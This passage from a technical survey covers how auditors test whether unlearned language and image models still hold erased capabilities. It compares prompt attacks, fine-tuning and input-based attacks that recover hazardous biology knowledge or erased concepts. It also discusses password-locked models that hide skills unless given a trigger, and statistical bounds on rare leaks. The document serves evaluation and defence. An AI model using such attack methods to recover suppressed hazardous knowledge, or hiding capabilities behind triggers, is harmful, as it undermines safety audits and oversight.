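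So repeated search kept finding new ways to recover the capability for a few rounds, and then found almost none. The low final rate may be partly due to damage to the model, since STEREO makes pictures noticeably worse. Each round also searched a different model, so some of the later vectors may exploit flaws that the repairs created. An auditor could avoid that problem by keeping the weights fixed and penalising similarity to vectors already found.

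### Many algorithms

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison of algorithms. They ran their eleven attacks on 65 models: eight saved during training with each of the eight unlearning methods, and one that was already public.

Two of the five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, follow gradients. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens that the model considers likely, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the suffix. The fifth was a manually written note that presented the questions as a verified answer key. The six tampering attacks disturbed embeddings or activations, pruned 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. Each attack had to work on all questions at once, so it couldn't just force individual answers.

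The table shows biology accuracy for the best model from each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27% | 67% | 40 points |
| Representation rerouting | 28% | 66% | 38 points |
| RepNoise | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| ELM | 38% | 71% | 33 points |
| PB&J | 32% | 64% | 32 points |
| RMU with adversarial training | 39% | 64% | 25 points |
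| RMU | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| TAR | 29% | 36% | 7 points |

The methods rank very differently under the two kinds of attack. Gradient difference looks best against prompts and second worst against tampering. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation is about −0.15, which is close to zero.

The best prompt attack raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%, although there was no unlearning to undo. A few points of any prompt attack's gain on an unlearned model may therefore come from better quiz technique.

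Che and colleagues recorded how much each of the eleven attacks raised each model's accuracy, then used principal component analysis to find out how many separate things the attacks measured. This method looks for a few underlying scores per model that can reproduce all the recorded gains. Three such scores, called components, accounted for 89% of the variation. The five prompt attacks gave especially similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so an auditor who runs all five gets much less evidence than five independent tests would provide.

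There are several reasons not to take the 89% too literally. The researchers didn't rescale the columns, so attacks with large gains, mostly fine-tuning, count for more. Nearly all the models come from eight training runs. The researchers also dropped translations and prompts with many examples from the suite because they consistently failed, but these attacks might work on other models.

A high correlation means that the same models were vulnerable to both attacks, but the attacks may have recovered different answers. Two prompts could each restore a fifth of a model's lost knowledge with little overlap.

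Mixing families of attack added information. Che and colleagues used each model's results under four attacks to predict its worst result under prompt attacks. Their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

### Fine-tuning as a guide to unseen prompts

Che and colleagues propose using fine-tuning to test models with a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. If a model withstands brief fine-tuning, it should also withstand prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

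The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. In a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that only the team members affiliated with it could see, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. For the other five models, fine-tuning gave too low an estimate of what the prompt attack could recover. Results from tampering attacks on the WMDP quiz also did not strongly predict results on the institute's own biology test, so the estimate may not carry over from one set of questions to another.

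If a model has a defence against fine-tuning, a failure to recover the capability by fine-tuning is no evidence that prompts would fail too. SpecDef, for example, stops ordinary training from working but leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so fine-tuning would recover nothing while every prompt attack would work as well as before. An auditor can detect such a defence by checking whether the model can still learn a harmless subject.

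The estimate can also fail if the auditor fine-tunes for too few steps. Che and colleagues describe all their runs as lasting at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. An attacker could fine-tune for much longer than any of these.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues tested *REBEL*, their evolutionary prompt search, on two models that had unlearned hazardous biology, one by negative preference optimisation (NPO) and the other by a simplified version, SimNPO. The models had similar quiz scores and relearned at a similar pace over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the prompt search succeeded on 60% of questions for the NPO model and 33% for the SimNPO model. This suggests that an auditor can't use fine-tuning to determine which of two models is safer behind a text interface. Fine-tuning could still give a ceiling, because two models can be at different distances below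 the same ceiling.

The prompt search's success rates can overstate how much the target model still knows, because the model that writes the prompts receives the correct answer and the probability the target model assigns to each option. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question and stops as soon as the correct option becomes the most probable. Against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to say "I don't know", the search succeeded on 93% of questions. The same base model scored 70% before unlearning in Che and colleagues' tests, so the search must have supplied some of the answers or steered the model towards them. Supplying answers can easily raise the search's success rate above that of fine-tuning. In one TOFU example, the rewritten prompt contained the city that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

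### Pictures, half-finished pictures and noise

The widest differences come from changing what goes into the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. Besides learned words and adversarial prompts, they tried three tests that involve no optimisation:

- **Inpainting.** The researchers mask part of a picture of the concept and have the unlearned model fill in the gap.
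- **Completion.** The original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the unlearned model does the rest.
- **Extra noise.** The researchers add more random noise than usual after each denoising step, which lets the picture drift further from its normal course. They generate several pictures and keep the one that best matches the concept.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column, where higher is better, shows how well each model still drew other things.

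| Erasure method | Adversarial prompt | Learned word | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
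| ESD-x | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

An auditor who tried only adversarial prompts would have rated RECE about as highly as gradient ascent. Testing with a learned word shows how misleading that rating would have been. STEREO resisted both attacks, but when the original model began a picture and the unlearned model finished it, the concept came back in about a fifth of pictures. The levelling-off in SuMa's experiment therefore applies to learned words and similar attacks, not to every kind of input.

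Two searches gave very different results on Task Vector, a method that trains a model to produce more of a concept and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Learned words brought the erased concept back only 6.2% of the time. But when Lu and colleagues gave the model Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with a piece missing, it filled in a recognisable version of the piece.

The inpainting scores are weaker evidence than this example. Task Vector scored 66.8%, but gradient ascent scored 61.7% even though the researchers saw little or no meaningful inpainting from it. The classifier judged the whole picture, most of which came from the original image. A narrower measure compared only the filled-in area with the concept's name. Task Vector scored 25.9 on this measure, between 29.5 for the original model and 22.7 for STEREO.

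The concept may also have come from the input rather than the unlearned model. The visible part of *The Starry Night* shows any competent model what sort of brushstrokes to continue. A half-finished picture may already contain the outline of a church, and STEREO's completion rate rose from 3.2% when the original model ran the first five steps to 21.2% when it ran the first ten. Gradient ascent's low rates show that a partial picture isn't always enough, but that model had also lost much of its ability to draw unrelated things. The fair comparison would be with a model that draws well but has never seen the concept.

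Adding extra noise avoids most of this difficulty, because no picture or optimised input carries the concept into the model. In some cases it recovered a church from the models treated with gradient ascent and STEREO, using the same prompt and seed for which learned words and adversarial prompts had failed. Learned words were still the strongest test overall. The averages don't show how many concepts only one test recovered, which an auditor needs to know when choosing a set of tests.

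### Hiding a capability to see which searches find it

Researchers don't know what is left to find in an ordinary unlearned model, so they can't tell what share of it a search found. They can avoid this problem by hiding a capability in a model themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions.

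Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but not to their hidden level, however many the researchers used.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers. It recovered most of the programming skill but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Adding demonstrations of middling quality often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

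When the researchers hid several subjects behind different passwords, training on one subject usually unlocked the others. By the repair standard, this looks more like one failure than several, so counting each subject separately would overstate what a search had found.

These results probably make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. In a small test, unlocking models that had been locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also consider their models poorly suited to testing prompt searches, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger ran a similar test, again using fine-tuning as the search, but they hid facts (birth years) instead of skills. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also uses password-locked models.

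To learn how searches complement each other, researchers would need to run every search on many capabilities hidden in several different ways. For each pair of searches, they could then count the capabilities that one found and the other missed. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how much of a skill each method recovered, which doesn't show whether different methods recover different skills.

### Searching for variety on purpose

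Most prompt searches look for the best input, and any variety in the results is a by-product. *REBEL* keeps the top 20 prompts after its first round, and nothing prevents all 20 from being rewordings of the same idea.

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each kind instead. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, which it uses to evolve training problems for language models. Applied to an audit, it would work like this:

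1. The auditor divides prompts into cells by their features, for example the language and the form of the question.
2. A few starting prompts go into their cells.
3. The algorithm picks a stored prompt, alters it, scores the new version and works out which cell it belongs to.
4. The new prompt takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

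The search therefore keeps a weak prompt in Welsh even if a hundred English ones score higher, and can build on it later. Researchers judge the result by the share of cells filled, which they call "coverage", and by the sum of the scores in those cells. But a filled cell means only that the search tried something there, so it supports no conclusion about the other prompts in the cell.

*Diverse Prompts* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search on ordinary language tasks. MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the cells with high-quality prompts in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in 6. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the tasks. On a logic task, MAP-Elites reached many cells, but only 20% of those held a good prompt, and none of the good prompts included worked examples.

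Quality-diversity search also works with soft prompts. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved soft prompts of eight vectors, about 32,000 numbers in total, without gradients. On programming and creative writing, their method filled 46.4% more cells than an earlier quality-diversity method.

No published work appears to test quality-diversity search on an unlearned model. In the closest work, *ReLAPSe*, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write prompts that bring erased concepts back in image generators. They describe the prompts as diverse and say the method improves coverage of the model's internal space. But the reward measures only how much each prompt helps the image model recognise noise in a picture of the concept, so a prompt gets no credit for differing from the others.

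If someone runs the test, the choice of cells will matter a lot. Successful prompts in French, German and Dutch would fill three cells, but one repair might disable all three prompts. The auditor could check for this by repairing the model against one prompt and then trying the others, as Nguyen and colleagues did with vectors.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Auditors should start with the searches that need the least compute. In Che and colleagues' tests, GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while the embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Fine-tuning took at most 16 of each by their count, and even 50 steps of it would use a tiny fraction of GCG's compute. If fine-tuning on unrelated facts or harmless text clearly recovers the capability, and a never-trained control doesn't show the same gain, the auditor can reject the claim of removal without further searches.

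The rest of the budget depends on how people will use the model. If the developer plans to release the weights, the auditor should spend most of it on varied fine-tuning, with several learning rates and kinds of data. If users will only be able to send text, most of the money should go to prompts. An image model that accepts pictures needs tests with pictures. A reasonable split would be:

| Share of budget | Use |
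|---|---|
| 10% | Plain questions, repeated sampling and brief fine-tuning |
| 50% | One strong search for each kind of input or access that users will have |
| 20% | Restarts where results varied between runs, and a second algorithm of a different type |
| 20% | Never-trained controls and planted capabilities |

These shares are a judgement, not an experimental result. The second row gets the largest share because changing the kind of input or access made the largest differences, while the five prompt algorithms identified mostly the same models as weak. If one search keeps finding failures that remain after earlier repairs, the auditor should move money to it from searches that have stopped finding anything.

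Within a prompt search, it makes sense to start with many prompts. *REBEL* tested three schedules on 200 TOFU questions. Many prompts over a few rounds recovered 47.5% of the answers, a balanced schedule 42.0%, and fewer prompts over many rounds 51.0%. Most successes came in the early rounds, and the longest search gained too little to justify its running time. The final schedule used 1,500 prompts in the first round and far fewer in each of the next four.

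It remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from extra computation. *REBEL* compared up to 4,220 prompts per question with 1,000 repeated samples, and the computation required by Che and colleagues' attacks differed by a factor of hundreds. A second algorithm may find more failures only because it adds computing time. Researchers could test this by comparing one search run for twice as long with two different searches that take the same total time. They would need to test more than one base model, since all 65 of Che and colleagues' models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

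## Estimating the probability of what the search missed

When every search has failed, an auditor may still need to estimate how likely the capability is to reappear when the model is used. The simplest way is random sampling. For example, in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) generated 1,500 pictures with a version of Stable Diffusion from which golf balls had been erased using the RECE method. An image classifier found no golf balls in any of them.

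### What 1,500 clean samples prove

As with random points in an input region, n independent samples that each have a chance p of being a hit are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For a limit on p with 95% confidence, the auditor sets this to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 1,500 samples produce no hits, the hit rate is at most about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. That could still mean 2,000 hits in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, an auditor needs about three million samples with no hits.

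The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to samples that contain hits. Its upper limit is the hit rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer hits in n samples is 5%. One hit in 1,500 samples gives a limit of 0.32%, and five hits give 0.70%. Many papers, including Zhu's, report a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero hits, the upper limit of that interval is about 3.7 / n, or 0.25% for 1,500 samples.

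### What the number depends on

The limit holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. For nudity, Zhu's 1,500 pictures per model came from four explicit prompts, each with many random seeds. The intervals therefore account for variation between seeds but not between prompts. To account for both, an auditor has to draw a fresh prompt from a stated source, such as a company's logs, for each sample.

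The choice of prompts can greatly change the result. With the four explicit prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion let nudity through in 85.5% of pictures. On 931 prompts from a public benchmark, most of which don't openly ask for nudity, the rate was 14.1%.

The rate also depends on the detector. A second detector flagged 43.1% of the same pictures from Safe Latent Diffusion. Both detectors ranked the erasure methods in the same order, but an official deciding whether a rate is acceptable needs more than a ranking.

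False alarms matter most when the measured leak rate is low. Zhu concludes that every erasure method tested for nudity still leaks, including RECE at 1.4%. But Zhu also calculates that RECE's rate would fall to between 0% and 0.45% if the detector wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of clean pictures and missed a few real cases. All of RECE's apparent leaks could therefore be false alarms. Missed cases have the opposite effect, making the measured rate too low. After Zhu repaired another model, the main detector found no nudity in 1,500 pictures, but the second detector flagged about two.

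### Asking the same question many times

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) therefore sample many answers to one question and calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks unlearned information.

For Who Is Harry Potter, which still gives some correct answers under repeated sampling, the upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. But a high upper limit can also come from a small sample with no leaks, since 28 clean answers still leave the limit just above 10%.

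Each limit covers one question. For all the limits in a 55-question test to hold together with 95% confidence, each one needs about 99.9% confidence. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 7, so 1,024 clean answers per question give a limit of 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

For graded scores, such as word overlap with the right answer, Scholten and colleagues use a different limit:

Pr(score > x) ≤ share of samples above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

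Here 1 − α is the confidence level. This limit holds for every threshold x at once, but it is much less precise for rare leaks. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the second term is 3.8%, so the limit is at least 3.8% even if no sampled answer scores above x. An auditor who cares about rare leaks should choose one threshold before sampling and count the answers above it.

Scholten and colleagues also propose a defence, in which they train the model to give almost the same answer every time someone asks about the forgotten material. This makes leaks under repeated sampling less likely, but it may only suppress the knowledge.

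*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless.

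### Why a failed optimisation gives no probability

A prompt optimiser may try thousands of prompts, but it builds each one from earlier ones, so they are not independent samples. They are also not drawn from a distribution of prompts that people send. The rule of three therefore did not apply when Li and colleagues' search failed after 2,500 steps, and the failure gave no upper limit on how often users would succeed.

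Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisers can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

An auditor can still get a probability by treating each complete run as one sample. If 30 runs from independent random starts all fail, the chance that the next run succeeds is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the same search with the same budget. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits its estimates of security risk to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or weaker tool.

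### Sampling where hits are common

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities far below the limit of ordinary sampling. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution q in which hits are common, then corrects for having done so:

P(hit) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x)] × hit(x)

Here p(x) is how often the input x occurs in real use, and hit(x) is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Suppose one kind of prompt always brings back the capability and makes up one in 100,000 real prompts. If the auditor's search raises that share to half, each hit has a weight of 1/50,000. In 1,000 prompts there would be about 500 hits, and the estimate would be 500 × (1/50,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 real prompts would almost certainly contain no hits.

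Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model choosing a particular next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts per prompt distribution to learn the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

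"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of importance sampling. The first uses gradients to favour helpful tokens at each position separately. The second turns the GCG prompt search into a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. On average, both did better than methods that estimate the probability from the model's internal activity.

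If importance sampling finds no hits, its estimate is zero, and the auditor learns no more than from any other failed search. It also requires knowing p(x), how likely each prompt is in real use. Wu and Hilton made p(x) easy to calculate by drawing each token independently, but the tokens in real prompts depend on each other. For real prompts, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the distribution.

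Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to answers instead of prompts. They shift the activations of the model under test to make it less safe, sample answers from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the unaltered model is to produce it. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

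This method might work well for unlearning if the original model took the place of the unsafe version, though Angell and colleagues did not test this. The original model would write the forgotten answers, and the auditor would weight them by the unlearned model's probabilities. This weighting would keep the original model's knowledge from being counted as the unlearned model's. But if the unlearned model leaks in ways the original rarely would, the estimate could be far too low.

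An estimate for one wording of a question may also be of little use for another. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating without finding a hit

The probability of an output is sometimes easy to estimate even when no practical search can find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the outputs are spread so evenly that we can calculate how often each one occurs.

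Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates the probability of a rare output from the model's last activations on a sample of ordinary prompts. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 prompts, this produces 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many would yield the rare output. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

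Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this assumption with a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(score ≥ L₃) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₃, given score ≥ L₂)

The score measures how close an activation is to producing the rare output. The method starts with many typical activations, discards the low-scoring ones, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping them plausible. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time. Nine steps that each keep a tenth of the activations would reach a probability of one in a billion. But the researchers judge plausibility using a distribution they fitted to ordinary activations, which can be inaccurate for the rare activations that matter.

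Which method is better depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both about equally, multilevel splitting did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error for hazardous knowledge, but a method that usually overestimates still doesn't provide an upper limit on the probability.

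Both papers use models with at most four layers and define the event as a single token. Neither shows that such methods can estimate how often a large model would give a useful explanation of how to make a virus more dangerous.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from prompts that haven't yet failed. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They turn it into a score,

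ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set. For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the line predicts that the highest score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.4%, and the worst of 100,000 about 3.4%.

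The main experiment measured the probability that Claude models would write one specific harmful sentence about a dangerous chemical or biological substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

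The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to the model. It can also fail if a capability comes back only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, as in the password-locked models, because scores on prompts without the password may not show any trend that predicts the password's effect.

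An auditor could try the same extrapolation on an unlearned model by measuring how likely it is to write a forgotten answer under 1,000 wordings of the question, though this too is a proposal. The test would need a control model that was never trained on the answer, because every language model gives almost any short answer some small probability, and the most suggestive of 100,000 wordings might lead even the control to guess it.

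### The least-action audit

Zhu's least-action audit measures how hard an auditor has to push an image generator to make it draw an erased concept. If E is the event that the concept appears in the finished picture, the barrier is

B(E) = −log P(E)

A concept that appears in 1% of pictures has a barrier of 4.6, and one that appears in one picture in a million has a barrier of 13.8.

The method gets at this probability through the random noise that some samplers add at each denoising step. Occasionally the noise happens to push a picture towards the erased concept. An auditor can add deliberate pushes, u, and look for the weakest ones that produce the concept. Weak pushes look like ordinary noise, so the model could easily have taken the same path by chance. A standard theorem makes this exact:

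B(E) = minimum, over all u that always reach E, of the average of ½ × Σ ‖u_t‖² × Δt

Here u_t is the push at step t and Δt is the length of the step. The sum is the control cost, or "action". In the theorem, the pushes may depend on the noise as the picture develops.

For a real model, Zhu solves a simpler problem. The search adjusts one push for each of 20 steps to minimise

½ × Σ ‖u_t‖² × Δt + λ × max(0, τ − h)

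where h measures how clearly the concept appears, τ is the level that counts as success, and λ sets the penalty for falling short. The model's weights stay frozen. Two different image-recognition models have to agree that the concept is there, because a search can fool one of them. Each search takes one to five minutes on a graphics chip.

Zhu then compared the barriers with how often the erased concepts appeared in ordinary use, across 18 pairs of a concept and an erasure method. Zhu measured each rate on 1,500 pictures, using detectors that had played no part in the audit. The rank correlation was −0.76, so erased concepts tended to appear less often in models with higher barriers. In all 18 comparisons between two erasure methods on the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the method that had the higher barrier.

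This is a good result, but 11 of the 18 comparisons were easy because they involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged, has a barrier near zero and lets the concept through in most pictures. The barrier also got the other seven right. Zhu tested a much simpler measure too, the distance between the original and the edited weights. For concepts left out of the fitting, it predicted the order correctly in 18 of 19 pairs, compared with 18 of 18 for the barrier. However, the simpler measure needs the original weights and can't assess methods that leave the weights unchanged.

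The table shows the rate each barrier would imply if B(E) = −log P(E) applied, but the barriers can't serve as probabilities.

| Erased concept and method | Barrier | Rate the barrier would imply | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UCE | 3.9 | 2% | 16.4% |
| Nudity, ESD | 75.5 | 2 × 10^−33 | 9.8% |
| Nudity, RECE | 224.5 | 3 × 10^−98 | 1.4% |
| Church, UCE | 75.9 | 1 × 10^−33 | 85.9% |
| Church, RECE | 279.4 | 5 × 10^−122 | 7.0% |

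The concept "church" erased with UCE and the concept "nudity" erased with ESD have almost the same barrier, yet one leaks nearly nine times as often as the other. So an auditor can't use the barrier to compare concepts or decide whether a model is safe enough, but can use it to compare erasure methods on one concept.

Part of the gap arises because the search finds a good path rather than the best one. More computing time lowers the barrier, which fell from 240 to 146 for churches after RECE when Zhu raised the budget from 60 to 150 rounds of optimisation. The theory also describes a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, whereas the search and the 1,500-picture tests used a deterministic one, in which only the seed is random.

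Zhu claims only that the rankings are reliable, and reports that they stay the same with a larger budget. The published figures don't fully support the second claim. Three cases had barriers of 240, 249 and 250 at 60 rounds, but 146, 122 and 143 at 150 rounds, so the lowest became the highest. The original differences were small enough to be chance, since restarting the search changes a barrier by 8 to 38. None of the three cases shared a concept, so this doesn't contradict the 18 comparisons, but an auditor shouldn't rely on small differences.

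As with any search, a high barrier may only mean that the auditor missed an easier way to bring the concept back. Zhu also found that prompt attacks could still break some models with high barriers, and recommends using both tests. The audit also lacks a control model that was never trained on the concept. The image-recognition models that guide the pushes can recognize a church, so a strong enough push might make a generator draw one even if its training data had contained no churches.

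Nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A smaller model derived from the same family showed the same pattern on the two concepts tested.

Zhu also used the pushes for importance sampling, which does estimate a probability. On a toy model with two-dimensional data, it estimated a probability of about three in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. If it also worked on a full image generator, it would be more useful to an auditor than the barrier.

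### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

Once a search has found some failures, the auditor may want to know how likely the next sample is to reveal a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behavior on it, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the insect's species.

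The Good-Turing estimator needs only the number of species that have turned up exactly once, f₁, and the number of samples, n:

chance that the next sample shows a new species ≈ f₁ / n

This works because a sample removed at random would be new to the remaining samples only if its species had appeared exactly once. The chance of picking such a sample is f₁ / n.

If fuzzing has found no bug, Böhme uses the probability of seeing any new behaviour as an upper bound on the probability of finding a bug. This bound is less useful for unlearning, because an auditor who has independent clean samples and a reliable way to detect hits can already use the rule of three. That rule gives a smaller upper limit whenever more than three behaviours have appeared exactly once.

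Good-Turing could be more useful after an audit has found several kinds of failure. Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 independent prompts and gets 40 hits. The auditor groups together hits that the same repair stops, as in SuMa's experiment, and finds six kinds, two of which appeared only once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a seventh kind is then about 2 in 100,000, compared with an overall hit rate of 40 in 100,000. The first number estimates the hit rate that would remain if the developer fixed all six known kinds without creating new ones. This use is a proposal that adapts a method from software testing.

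Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how the estimator can fail when one sample reveals many new things at once. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a part of the code that earlier runs had missed, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives three runs and an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, this method's typical error was about a fifth of the original estimator's.

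A more serious problem arises when earlier results guide the search. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for independent samples greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on them might stop testing when the true risk is still so high that reaching the target would take orders of magnitude longer. By contrast, Böhme's 2018 study had found reasonably accurate estimates even for a fuzzer that adapts.

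Correcting for the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators for adaptive fuzzers on eight programs. One was too low by an average of 3.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 2,600). The other two were too high by factors of about 70 and 33.

Most of the stronger prompt searches adapt in the same way. *REBEL*, for instance, keeps its most successful prompts and rewrites them. If an auditor counted every prompt tried as a sample, n would include many early prompts that had little chance of success, so f₁ / n could be far too low.

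Treating complete runs as samples avoids this, as it does for failed optimisations. Suppose an auditor starts 50 runs independently, each with the same budget, and three of them each find a kind of failure that no other run finds. The chance that another run would find a new kind of failure is about 6%. Fifty full runs of a strong search take a lot of compute, and the estimate applies only to that search, so a different search might find a new kind of failure on its first run.

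## What an audit report should state

Suppose two auditors test the same unlearned model, and both report that no attack succeeded. In trials on models with deliberately hidden capabilities, the first auditor found 90% of them and the second found 20%. If the capability was 50% likely to be recoverable before testing, the first auditor's result lowers that probability to 9%, while the second's alone would lower it only to 44%.

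These figures come from Bayes' rule. Write π for the probability, before the search, that the capability is recoverable, and d for the share of recoverable capabilities that the search detects. After the search fails, the probability is

π × (1 − d) / [π × (1 − d) + (1 − π)]

This estimate of d is rough, because planted capabilities may be easier to find than whatever unlearning has left behind. But if a report states only that no attack succeeded, readers can't estimate d at all, since the auditor may have tried only three prompts.

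### Nine items to report

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The capability, the test for it and the score that counts as recovery | A model can fail a quiz and keep the skill behind it |
| The access the auditor had, and the access users will have | A search limited to text can't support a claim about public weights |
| Each search method, with its starts, steps and computing time | A search may fail only because it stopped early |
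| The controls and their scores | The search itself may have supplied the answers |
| The detection rate on planted capabilities | A failed search means little if it usually misses what is there |
| The best recovery by each method | An average can hide the one attack that worked |
| The relearning cost, both in total and relative to a never-trained control | The total shows what an attacker has to spend, and the ratio shows whether the model kept anything |
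| A probability bound and the source of its prompts | A bound for ordinary users doesn't apply to attackers |
| What the auditor did not search | Readers may otherwise assume that the model passed |

The first item must also state what the developer claims. Yoon and colleagues recommend interpreting any unlearning claim according to its guarantee and its reference model. A deletion claim requires comparison with a retrained model, and a safety claim requires a worst-case search.

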